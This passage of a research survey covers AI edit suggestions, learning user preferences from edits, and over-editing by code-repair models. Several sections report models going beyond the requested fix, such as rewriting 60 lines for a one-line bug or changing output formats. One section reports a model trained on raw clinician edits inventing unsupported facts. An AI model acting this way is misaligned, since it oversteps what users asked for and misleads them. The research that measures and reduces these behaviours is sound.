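The suggestions now also appear further from the cursor. Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026), in *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, describe extending Copilot's predictions to anywhere in the file. In September, VS Code (2026) announced a single model for completions, nearby edits and distant edits. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (2026) combines a neural model with the editor's own tools to predict edits across a whole project.

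### Do working tools undo edits too?

In *EditFlow*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial tools, Cursor and Claude Code, by replaying 50 real changes to Python projects one edit at a time. After each edit, they asked each tool what should come next. They had already marked by hand which edits would follow naturally from which others.

| The suggested edit | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
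| Follows naturally from an earlier edit | 28.2% | 34.2% |
| Belongs to the real change but comes too soon | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Undoes an edit already made | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Doesn't appear in the real change | 55.5% | 51.2% |

In one replay, the developer was adding a parameter to a function and had just updated the function's body to use it. Cursor correctly proposed the next function to update, but also proposed reverting the edit to the body.

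Undoing edits made up about a tenth of the unsuitable suggestions here, compared with 71% of the frontier models' errors on DECODE's synthetic problems. The tools' task was easier in that they were given only complete edits and the developer's own description of the change, both of which probably make it clearer that an edit is deliberate. The last row of the table may overstate the number of bad suggestions, since a developer might have welcomed an edit that the original change didn't include.

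Liu and colleagues then used another model to compare each suggestion with the developer's last edit and hold back any that didn't follow from it. These suggestions can reappear when the developer reaches the relevant part of the work. In a trial with 32 developers, people finished their tasks 25% faster with the filter.

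## How can a system learn lasting preferences from a user's past edits?

A user who changes the dates in one report may have to make the same change in the next. A system could prevent this by learning from the first edit, if that edit reflects a *latent preference*, a lasting, unstated wish that shows in the user's edits. But the edit might instead correct a fact or meet a temporary need. A system that stores every edit as a preference will repeat one-off changes where nobody wants them.

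### Facts, passing needs and habits

Doctors' edits are often mixed evidence of their preferences. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 patient encounters in which an AI model drafted a note from the conversation and the clinician edited it. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one edit that nothing in the model's input supports. The doctor may have seen a new laboratory result or spoken to a colleague. Such an edit provides information about the patient but little about how the doctor likes notes to be written.

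Jeong and colleagues also distinguish changes that most clinicians would want from personal habits, such as using bullet points or abbreviations. It is hard to tell from a single edit which kind it is. When they had a language model classify 25 edits to hospital summaries, it agreed with the majority of three nurse practitioners on 13, about as many as random guessing would. The nurse practitioners were unanimous on only 16.

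Repetition helps a system recognize a lasting preference. Someone who writes out the month in five reports in a row probably prefers dates that way. But people want different things in different settings, so the system also has to learn when each preference applies.

### CIPHER, step by step

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set out a framework for this problem, called PRELUDE, and an algorithm for it, called CIPHER. The algorithm doesn't retrain the language model. It keeps a history of short descriptions such as "informal, no closing" and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt. Each round goes as follows:

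1. The user supplies a context *x*, such as notes for an email.
2. CIPHER turns the context into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its content) and finds the *k* past contexts whose vectors point in the most similar directions.
3. It retrieves the descriptions stored with those contexts. If there are several, the language model condenses them into one description, *f*.
4. The model writes a draft *y* from *x* and *f*.
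5. The user edits the draft into *y′* or leaves it alone. The cost of the round is the edit distance between *y* and *y′*, counted in tokens.
6. If the cost is no more than a small tolerance, δ, CIPHER keeps *f* as the preference for this context. Otherwise it shows the model both versions and asks for a description that explains the edit.
7. CIPHER stores that description with the context's vector.

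The retrieved descriptions serve as a rough prior, and step 6 infers a preference that would make the observed edit likely, although CIPHER doesn't calculate probabilities. PRELUDE assumes that a latent preference drives every edit, so step 6 prompts for the user's "generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting", with no way to record that the user was correcting a fact.

### Three emails

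Suppose Priya asks for an email telling her friend Sam that her flat has flooded. The history is empty, so the model writes in its usual style:

"Dear Sam, I am writing to let you know that my flat has flooded. Kind regards, Priya"

She changes this to "Hi Sam, my flat has flooded!" If we count whole words and ignore punctuation, she has made one substitution and 11 deletions, an edit distance of 12. This is above the threshold δ, set at 2, so CIPHER asks the model to explain the edit and stores the answer, "informal, brief, no closing".

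Next, Priya needs to tell her manager that the stock count is finished. The history contains only one entry, so CIPHER retrieves it even though the two emails have little in common. The draft is too casual, so she adds a formal greeting and closing. CIPHER stores "polite, formal greeting and closing" with this context.

The third email tells Sam about an angry neighbour. Suppose its similarity to the first context is 0.8 and to the second is 0.3. If *k* is 1, CIPHER uses the informal description, and the model writes "Hi Sam, my neighbour is furious about the leak!" Priya changes "furious" to "livid". The cost is 1, so CIPHER stores the informal description again. The draft already followed Priya's preference, so if CIPHER had asked the model to explain this edit, the answer might have been that she had no particular preference.

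If *k* is 5, CIPHER retrieves both descriptions and has to reconcile "no closing" with "formal closing". Retrieving more entries protects against one bad inference but can mix preferences from different settings.

### Two hundred rounds with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 rounds of summarizing and 200 rounds of email writing. The documents came from five sources for summaries and four for emails, and each source had its own hidden preference. For example, an email about a personal problem had to be informal, conversational and short, with no closing. CIPHER was not given the source of any document.

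GPT-4 played the user. It first judged whether the draft suited the hidden preference and rewrote the draft only if it did not. Without this first step, it edited every draft, even those that already suited the preference.

The table gives the total edit cost and how often the inferred preference was closer to the true preference than to any other source's. Guessing would be right 20% of the time for summaries and 25% for emails. MPNET and BERT are models that turn text into vectors.

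| Method | Cost, summaries | Right preference | Cost, emails | Right preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | – | 31,103 | – |
| One preference from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 22% | 24,562 | 26% |
| One preference, revised every round | 57,915 | 23% | 26,852 | 24% |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | – | 32,405 | – |
| CIPHER with MPNET, *k* = 5 | 32,974 | 48% | 10,058 | 47% |
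| CIPHER with BERT, *k* = 5 | 35,811 | 48% | 8,391 | 36% |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 100% | 1,851 | 100% |

The best versions of CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 32% for summaries and 73% for emails. Learning a single preference for all summaries was worse than learning nothing, which makes sense when the user wants one source summarized as a children's story and another as bullet points. CIPHER's prompts were also much shorter than those containing past edits, and for emails it used less than a fifth as many tokens.

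The large reduction in editing for emails is weak evidence that CIPHER had learned what each kind of email required. Only about 26% of the contexts it retrieved came from the right source, which is close to chance. The version whose drafts needed the least editing also identified the right preference least often of the four tested. CIPHER's description of a user's preference comes entirely from what it retrieves, so near-random retrieval is hard to reconcile with preferences that were right 36% to 49% of the time. For summaries, 66% to 82% of the retrieved contexts came from the right source, but the reduction in editing was smaller.

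Gao and colleagues found that most failures on summaries occurred when the model tried to explain an edit. It often missed that the user had switched to the second person or wanted short sentences. The model could also lose detail when it condensed several descriptions. If some used "second-person narrative" and others "narrative", it tended to keep only "narrative".

A small trial with people supported the ranking of the methods. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one written from past edits. Three people also edited 20 summaries, and their edits averaged 211 tokens for CIPHER's summaries and 98 for those written from the true preference. But the researchers told participants which style to prefer, so the trial didn't show whether CIPHER could discover people's own preferences.

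### PROSE

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) changes both the algorithm and the evidence. Its method, PROSE, learns from text the user wrote without help. PROSE drafts the same piece, compares its draft with the user's version, and revises its description of the user's preferences. It then redrafts from the revised description and compares again, up to five times, whereas CIPHER makes only one attempt at an explanation.

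PROSE then splits the description into parts and checks each against the user's earlier writing. A language model scores how well each sample supports a part, from −2 for a clear contradiction to 2 for clear support. Suppose "keeps it brief" scores 2, 1 and 2 on three emails, an average of 1.67, while "mentions family" scores 2, 0 and −1, an average of 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, PROSE keeps the first and drops the second. This check helps separate lasting preferences from things that only one email needed.

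In tests with four language models, PROSE scored 33 points higher than CIPHER on a scale where 0 means writing with no knowledge of the user's preferences and 100 means writing with the true ones. The scores below are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| CIPHER | 40 |
| One-step method like CIPHER, with PROSE's prompts | 61 |
| PROSE | 73 |
| User's past writing in the prompt | 84 |
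| PROSE and past writing together | 88 |

Better prompts account for 21 of the 33 points, and repeated revision with checking accounts for the other 12. The check itself added less than two points, partly because the preferences it removed had seldom affected the text. Showing the model past writing worked better than PROSE on average, though PROSE was slightly ahead with GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models. But the user can read and correct a written description, and PROSE needs about a tenth as many prompt tokens when it writes. Learning the description takes about six times as many tokens as the one-step method.

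Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave both PROSE and CIPHER writing samples, so these results don't show that PROSE would be better at learning from edits. GPT-4o again played the user. In a separate test, 16 people preferred the combined method's text in 69% of comparisons with text based on past writing alone and in 92% of comparisons with CIPHER's text.

They chose writing samples because they expected a draft to influence how its editor writes. The disadvantage is that the user has to write from scratch, which is the work many people want an assistant to do.

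### Does an edit show what the user would have written?

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how AI drafts influence real people's writing. Their 81 participants wrote some personal pieces, such as wedding vows or an apology, on their own and edited AI drafts of others. The researchers then used a model to measure how similar the texts were in style.

Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the edited drafts were still closer to AI writing than to what that person wrote alone. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than the person's own unassisted writing. Participants still thought their edited drafts represented their style as well as the pieces they had written alone.

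A system that treated these edited drafts as perfect examples of personal style would partly learn its own style. That may not be a mistake, since the participants were content with the results. They may have wanted something that sounded enough like them, without caring whether it matched what they would have written unaided. Either way, the direction of a user's edits is better evidence of their preferences than the exact final text.

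An earlier theory already treats edits this way. In *coactive learning*, which Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) introduced in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, the user's correction only has to improve on what the system offered. Let U(y) be the value of a result to the user, y the system's result, ȳ the user's improved version and y* the best possible result. The correction is *α-informative* if

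U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α × (U(y*) − U(y))

Suppose a draft is worth 40 to the user, the edited version 55 and the best possible version 100. The edit gains 15 of the 60 points available, so α is 0.25. The system learns only that the user preferred the edited version to the draft, not any of these values.

The simplest algorithm, the *preference perceptron*, scores a result by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the products. After a correction, it adds the features of the user's version to the weights and subtracts those of its own draft. If the draft had a formal greeting and six sentences, and the user's version had no formal greeting and four sentences, the weight on formal greetings falls by 1 and the weight on length falls by 2. Future results with those features score lower.

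Shivaswamy and Joachims proved a limit on the average regret, meaning how much less the system's results are worth than the best ones. After T rounds,

average regret ≤ (sum of ξ) / (αT) + 2RW / (α√T)

R is the largest possible size of a set of features, and W is the size of the user's true weights. Each ξ (xi) measures how far a correction fell short of being α-informative. If no correction falls short, the first term is zero and quadrupling the number of rounds halves the limit. Small improvements therefore still lead towards the best result, but more slowly, because an α of 0.25 makes the limit four times as high as an α of 1. If users regularly make things worse, the first term may never disappear.

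The assumption held fairly well in a study of 16 students using a search engine. The researchers treated clicks as corrections and moved the clicked results to the top. Independent assessors judged the new order better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%.

*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to language models. Its method, CoRLL, trains a model to prefer the edited text to its own. In tests on three writing tasks, it learned faster than the usual approach, in which a person chooses between two texts that the model wrote. An edit can show the model a better text that it would have taken a long time to produce by chance.

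### Three ways to train on edits

CIPHER and PROSE change only the prompt. With thousands of edits, a developer can also train the model itself. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to do so. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the trained model writes y in context x, and let π₀ be the original model.

The first way is to copy the edited version. Training maximises the average of

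log π(y′ | x)

The second is to prefer the edited version to the draft. Training maximises the average of

log σ(β log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)])

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that limits how far the model moves from the original model. The expression rises when training makes the edited version more probable relative to the draft.

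The third way treats edit distance as a cost. A separate model, C, learns to predict how much editing a text will need by minimising the average squared error. Training then minimises the average, over texts the model writes, of

C(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The second term penalises departures from the original model. For their proofs, Misra and colleagues use a cautious version of C that assumes the highest cost consistent with the data.

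To compare copying with preferring, they assume that users' edits tend towards an ideal. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user turns y into y′, and let π* be the ideal model. The assumption is

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

The researchers assume that if the ideal model is four times as likely to write one version as another, users are four times as likely to change the worse version into the better one as to do the reverse. They also assume that every edit has at least a probability γ (gamma) of reaching the best answer at once. Together, these assumptions mean that at most 1 − γ of the distance from the ideal remains after one round of editing. That is at most a fifth if γ is 0.8, but up to nine tenths if γ is 0.1.

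This is why copying works best with thorough editors. If users make only small improvements, a model that copies them perfectly may still be far from the ideal, and the proof doesn't guarantee that more data will close the gap. Preferring the edited version avoids this limit, but it may need a lot of data if the recorded drafts and edits cover few of the texts the model might write. Learning from the amount of editing can be the most efficient approach when that amount follows a simple pattern.

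In this theory, the ideal model produces texts that need little editing and stays close to the original model. A draft therefore counts as good even when users leave it unedited because they are busy.

### Choosing among trained models

Developers may not know how thorough their users are, so Misra and colleagues train several models and choose among them during use. In round *t*, their method picks the model with the lowest value of

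average cost so far − a × √(log t / n)

where n is the number of times it has used that model and *a* sets how willing it is to explore. Suppose one model has an average cost of 0.40 after 14 uses and another has 0.45 after five. In round 20, with *a* at 0.2, their values are about 0.31 and 0.30. The method tries the second model, because five uses are too few to show that it is worse.

In the experiments, language models again played the users. Thorough editors applied every part of a hidden preference, while partial editors applied only some parts, chosen at random. The researchers trained on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails, then tested each model for 200 rounds with a thorough editor. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft.

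| Training method | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Copy and prefer together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results broadly fit the theory. Copying lost most of its benefit on summaries when the training edits were partial, and with partial editors, preferring did better than copying on both tasks. The case for choosing during use is weaker, because training one model on both objectives gave a lower cost in three of the four settings. Each method was about 0.16 behind the best result in its worst setting, which is a tie given the variation between runs. The researchers didn't test learning from cost, because the cautious version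 is difficult to implement.

Their theory treats an edit as depending on the context, the draft and chance. But a doctor may add a laboratory result that appears in neither the context nor the draft, and a model trained to copy such edits can learn to invent results. Jeong and colleagues demonstrated this with hospital summaries. Real clinicians' edits weren't available for public research, so the team had GPT-5.5 edit AI drafts to match what clinicians had written about the same patients. They then trained three small models to copy the edited versions.

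Models trained on the raw edits included more of what clinicians had considered important, but made more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Undoing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented this loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients, and in eight cases they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. After filtering, the trained model's summary was at least as well supported as the original's in nine cases. The filter needs a record of everything the model had access to when it wrote the draft, which a system that stores only the draft and the edited version won't have.

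### When the user changes nothing

When a user leaves a draft unedited, CIPHER treats this as confirmation of the preference it used to write the draft. The preference perceptron learns nothing in this case, because the draft and the final version have the same features. Copying trains the model to repeat the draft, whether the user liked it or was in a hurry.

How strongly a missing edit suggests that a draft is good depends on the user's habits. Suppose 60% of drafts are good and the user leaves 95% of those alone. If they also leave 40% of the poor ones alone, Bayes' rule gives an unedited draft a 78% chance of being good (0.57 out of 0.73). If they are busy and leave 80% of the poor ones alone, the chance is 64%, barely above the initial 60%. Even a deliberate acceptance can be provisional, as when the developers in DECODE abandoned code soon after accepting it.

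Simulated users don't get tired or bored, which may make these methods look better than they are. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested two simple ways of learning from edits to summaries, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. One put the last five edits in the prompt, and the other kept a running list of inferred preferences. After a single edit from the simulated user, both did better than a system that learned nothing, but then they stopped improving.

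When the users were people, putting their past edits in the prompt brought no significant improvement across ten summaries. Drafts written from the running list needed less editing by the end, but the researchers doubt that the method was the reason. Participants using it had to wait longer for each draft and mostly just cut sentences, and those who stayed may have been the ones willing to do the least work.

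People also edited differently from GPT-4o. When writing for children, they cut summaries to 88 tokens on average, while GPT-4o's edited versions averaged 157. GPT-4o's style was more exaggerated and more consistent, which made its preferences easier to infer.

The study is too small to settle whether such methods help, since it analysed only 30 of the 76 people recruited. Its methods were also simpler than CIPHER, and participants wrote for an assigned audience instead of following their own taste. Gröner and Chiou removed 16 people who had left the first summary unchanged because they assumed these people weren't taking the task seriously, but CIPHER would have recorded the same behaviour as approval.

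When people did edit, how much they changed was only a rough guide to what they thought of the draft. The correlation between edit distance and their ratings of how well the draft suited its audience was −0.32, where −1 would mean that more editing always went with a proportionally lower rating. Edit distance also doesn't measure how much a change matters. Correcting a wrong deadline may take one token, while rearranging a satisfactory paragraph takes 50, so a system that minimises edit distance gains more from learning the user's favourite paragraph order than from getting the deadline right.

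## Do language models change too much when they correct?

Most of what people give a model to correct is already right. A program with one wrong comparison may have 30 other lines that work, and those lines are evidence of what the author wanted. The author chose how to structure them and what form their output takes, sometimes for reasons that no test or comment records. A model that rewrites the whole program discards that evidence, even if the new version runs. This is *over-editing*, which means changing more of an existing artefact than the correction requires.

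Larger changes also take longer to review, and the size of a change helps predict defects, according to research that Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) summarise in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*. A corrected program that looks nothing like the original may also confuse learners. For this reason, Shirafuji, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5*, had a model write 100 versions of each faulty program and picked the correct one closest to the original. It differed from the original by 6.84 character edits on average, compared with 10.76 for the learners' own eventual fixes. The comparison slightly favours the model because it leaves out the 8% of programs that the model never repaired.

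### A one-line bug and a 60-line repair

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured over-editing by planting small bugs in working code. They took 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a public set with solutions and tests, and made one or two changes to each solution, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. They kept a faulty program only if it failed the tests. Reversing the planted changes gives a known repair, which edits a single token in half the problems and never touches more than two lines.

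Let C be the faulty program, G the known repair and M the model's repair. Then

excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where d is the edit distance in tokens divided by the length of the longer program. Suppose the faulty program has 100 tokens and the known repair replaces one of them, so d(G, C) is 0.01. If a model replaces 25 tokens and adds 50 more, d(M, C) is 75/150, or 0.5, and the excess is 0.49. The researchers averaged this figure over only the repairs that passed the tests.

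One of the bugs was an off-by-one boundary, and changing one line fixed it. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Both versions passed the same five tests. The researchers gave the problem to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines per model ranged from 2 to 60, so the problem didn't require a long repair.

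Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a model would change less code if asked to. The plain request ended "Fix and complete my function", and the other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows results for some of the models with reasoning switched on, and the average over all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Success means passing the tests on the first attempt.

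| Model | Success, plain request | Excess distance | Success, asked to preserve | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |
| Average of 50 settings | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

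The extra clause reduced the average excess by a third and raised success by 2.3 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it leads a model to treat the existing code as evidence to preserve rather than as a draft to improve. Rewriting less may also help by giving the model fewer chances to make new mistakes. The plain request probably encouraged some of the over-editing, since it asked the model to "complete" functions that were already complete. Both versions used that word, though, so it can't explain the difference between them.

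Firmer instructions had a larger effect on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model. A limit of three edited lines cut its excess distance from 0.123 to 0.024 and left its success rate at about 79%. Neither reasoning nor a larger model reliably reduced over-editing. Of the bug types the researchers singled out for over-editing, models repaired wrong slice boundaries (which part of a list to take) most often but also made the largest excess edits there, so over-editing was not simply a sign that a bug was hard.

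Asking a model for small changes can make its repairs less likely to be correct. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to make minimal changes when repairing code in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The share of repairs that were correct and no larger than the reference fix rose from 2% to 22%, but the share that were correct, whatever their size, fell from 70% to 56%.

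### What the extra edits do

To find out what models were adding, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs from five models, all with an excess distance of at least 0.5. A repair could have more than one label.

| Kind of over-editing | Share of repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad checks and fallbacks | 64% | Handling several new types of input when one condition was wrong |
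| Rewriting how the data is processed | 63% | Replacing a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
| Changing outputs or side effects | 35% | Writing one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Adding features | 24% | Giving a plot a legend, a grid and extra lines |
| Adding backup data or resources | 3% | Supplying a fixed list of common words in case the usual one is missing |

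The third kind is probably the most dangerous. The repair passed its tests, but another program that reads the file one record at a time would fail on a JSON array. Extra checks can also change behaviour, for instance by rejecting input that the original accepted.

Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. Where the majority had a preference, they judged the repair with the lower excess distance easier to review in 95% of cases and more faithful to the original in 97%. The second figure is unsurprising, since excess distance is close to a measure of faithfulness to the original. The developers were judging other people's code, so their answers don't show which repair the author would have wanted.

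In a separate check of 100 repairs with a high excess distance, one annotator found unnecessary edits in 79 and judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes. The other four were unclear. A high excess distance therefore usually indicates over-editing, but some valid fixes also score high.

### Training models to change less

A user can forget to ask for a small change, so researchers have tried to train the habit into the model. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programs with planted bugs and compared several methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to copy the known repairs. In *reinforcement learning*, it tries its own repairs and receives a score for each. Here a failing repair scored −0.2 and a passing one scored

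0.1 − excess edit distance

Two of the methods in the table train the model on its own attempts, one to copy its smallest passing repairs and the other to prefer the smallest to the largest. The LiveCodeBench score measures general coding ability, and the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Success, familiar kinds of bug | Success, new kinds of bug | Excess distance, new kinds | General coding ability |
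|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the known repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Copy its own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Prefer smallest to largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model trained to copy known repairs seems to have learned to reverse the particular changes it had seen, and it lost much of its general ability. Reinforcement learning produced small repairs without that loss. On real Java bugs from Defects4J, the model trained with reinforcement learning also used about a third fewer token edits, though it repaired only 7% of the bugs, about the same as before training.

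Under this scoring rule, a passing repair with an excess of 0.35 scores −0.25, which is worse than failing. This penalty is reasonable only because the researchers already knew a tiny repair existed. It could also teach a model to avoid valid alternatives like the 17 in the manual check.

PRepair, the method that Ke and colleagues developed, avoids both problems. It gives an incorrect repair 0 and a correct one

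1 − β × penalty

where the penalty lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for repairs that change more lines than the model's other correct attempts at the same bug. It therefore doesn't need a known repair to compare with. In the main Python setting β was 0.05, so a correct repair always scored at least 0.95, however large it was. The penalty also applied only once at least 80% of the attempts at a bug were correct, so the model had to learn to fix the bug before it learned to do so neatly.

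The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A "small" repair is correct and changes no more lines than the reference fix.

| Training | Python, correct | Python, small | Verilog, correct | Verilog, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| PRepair | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Rewarding correctness alone produced more correct repairs but made over-editing much worse. This may help explain why capable commercial models over-edit, if their developers also reward them mainly for passing tests.

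One of the Python problems shows how a rewrite can break code that worked. The function should take a number as text and round it to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The faulty version rounded halves the wrong way but handled empty text correctly. The model trained only for correctness rewrote the function, but its version still got negative halves wrong and no longer handled empty text. The PRepair model swapped the two rounding operations and changed nothing else.

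*PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps supervised fine-tuning but gives more weight to code that should stay the same. It lines up each faulty program with its corrected version and finds the tokens that appear in both. During training, a mistake on one of these tokens counts twice as much as a mistake on a token that had to change, so the model learns to copy by default. PAFT also presents the smallest corrections first and trains on the faulty code as well as the corrected code.

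For example, a Java program looped through a list of options and should have skipped any that were switched off. It used `break`, which ends the loop, where it needed `continue`, which moves on to the next option. The untrained model rewrote the condition, moved other statements and failed the tests. The model with ordinary fine-tuning fixed the bug but also added a check for empty values. The PAFT model only changed `break` to `continue`.

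PAFT raised the share of Defects4J bugs that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fixed on its first attempt from 5.8% to 10.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 6.1%. PAFT also reduced the average edit distance of passing patches from 143 characters to 81, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 94. Asking the untrained model for a minimal change raised success to 8.3% but didn't make the patches smaller. Weighting the shared tokens four times as heavily made the results worse, with 8.2% success and an average distance of 107, perhaps because the model learned too little about the tokens it had to change.

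PAFT did better on unfamiliar bugs than Zhu and colleagues' supervised model, possibly because its training examples were more varied, with corrections that changed between 1 and 119 lines. The edit distances are harder to compare because each method's average covers only the bugs that method fixed.

### How many of the edited lines were necessary?

A program can have several bugs, and a model may fix some and miss others while rewriting lines that were fine. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, score these separately:

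precision = edited lines that a fix needed / all edited lines

recall = bugs fixed / bugs planted

If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both by changing ten lines, recall is 100% and precision is 20%. To judge each bug separately, the benchmark starts from the correct program, replaces that bug's known fix with the model's version and runs the tests. For one-line bugs, the benchmark allows up to two extra lines per bug without lowering precision if the model's own fix needs them.

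The researchers had models plant the bugs, and told every model they tested to make minimal changes. These are some of the results on 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
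| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |

DeepSeek passed the tests most often but had the second-lowest precision in the table. In a smaller set with longer bugs, GPT-5.5 passed the tests for 84% of programs with 61% precision, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 85% with 78% precision. Letting models try again with the test results raised their pass rates but didn't improve precision. When the researchers stopped asking for minimal changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%.

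The scores in the table are lower than they would be on a random sample, because the researchers removed programs that at least seven of nine models had fixed perfectly. With those included, Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision is 78% and GPT-5.1-Codex's is 50%. Chai and colleagues also inspected patches that passed the tests with imperfect precision, and found that about 2% had been penalised for fixing real bugs in the supposedly correct solutions.

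### Does this contradict the failures of minimal change?

Models score higher in these studies when they change as little as possible, even though the smallest valid repair often misses what the user meant. These findings are compatible because the researchers planted the bugs and so knew the right repair, which was nearly always small. Their tests measure how well a model preserves the rest of the program, not how well it would infer an intent that nobody had written down.

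Repairing `countUpper`, the Java function that counts uppercase vowels at even positions, takes both abilities. The intended repair capitalises all three lowercase vowels, including the two that the failing test doesn't expose, and leaves the loop unchanged.

Excess edit distance wouldn't identify that repair without the answer. If passing that test were the only requirement, the one-letter change would score better because it edits fewer tokens.

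"Change little" is therefore a weak rule for guessing what someone wants, because the right correction may be large. Once a system has settled on what they want, leaving unrelated parts alone is a much safer rule. In Bayesian terms, a failing test is evidence that the user didn't intend the faulty behaviour, but it is seldom much evidence against unrelated lines. The same reasoning favours keeping the half-finished edits that models often undo, since the user has just written them on purpose.

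### Patches in real projects

Outside these tests, it is harder to tell which changes the user's intent requires. Goel and colleagues examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, all run through GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally fixed the issue. However, 61% of the extra edits were to tests and 13% to documentation, which a reviewer may welcome. The added tests caught 68% of the small bugs that the researchers planted to check them.

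To find unnecessary changes, the researchers removed each changed block of code in turn and reran the tests. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch could be removed individually without making a test fail, compared with about 14% in a developer's. By this measure, agents over-edit slightly less than developers.

But a block of code may be wanted even if the patch passes the tests without it. Judged by the tests alone, a third of the blocks across all the developers' patches would be unneeded. The researchers also tried a broader rule that counted a block as needed if its effect matched the developer's patch. Under that rule, only 3% of the developers' blocks were unneeded, and agents did worse than developers by 4.5 percentage points. The broader rule favours developers because their own patch is the standard, so it is unclear which group adds more unwanted code.

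Trimming a patch automatically can also remove code it needs. When the researchers removed every block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's tests and the project's existing tests, they eliminated 67% of the unneeded code. But more than half of the blocks they removed were needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved the task. Most of the needed code they removed handled situations that neither set of tests covered. Early repair tools deleted useful features for the same reason. Asking each model to justify its own changes broke only 1.8% of patches, but it found just 36% of the unneeded code.

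Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, report better results from a separate step that refines a finished patch. This step reduced the average patch from 242% larger than the developers' to 4% larger, and the patches solved as many issues or more. PRepair, which Ke and colleagues trained on single functions, made patches for whole projects less likely to be correct. Training a model to make small local edits may not suit repairs that have to change several files.

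### Grammar correction and fluent rewriting

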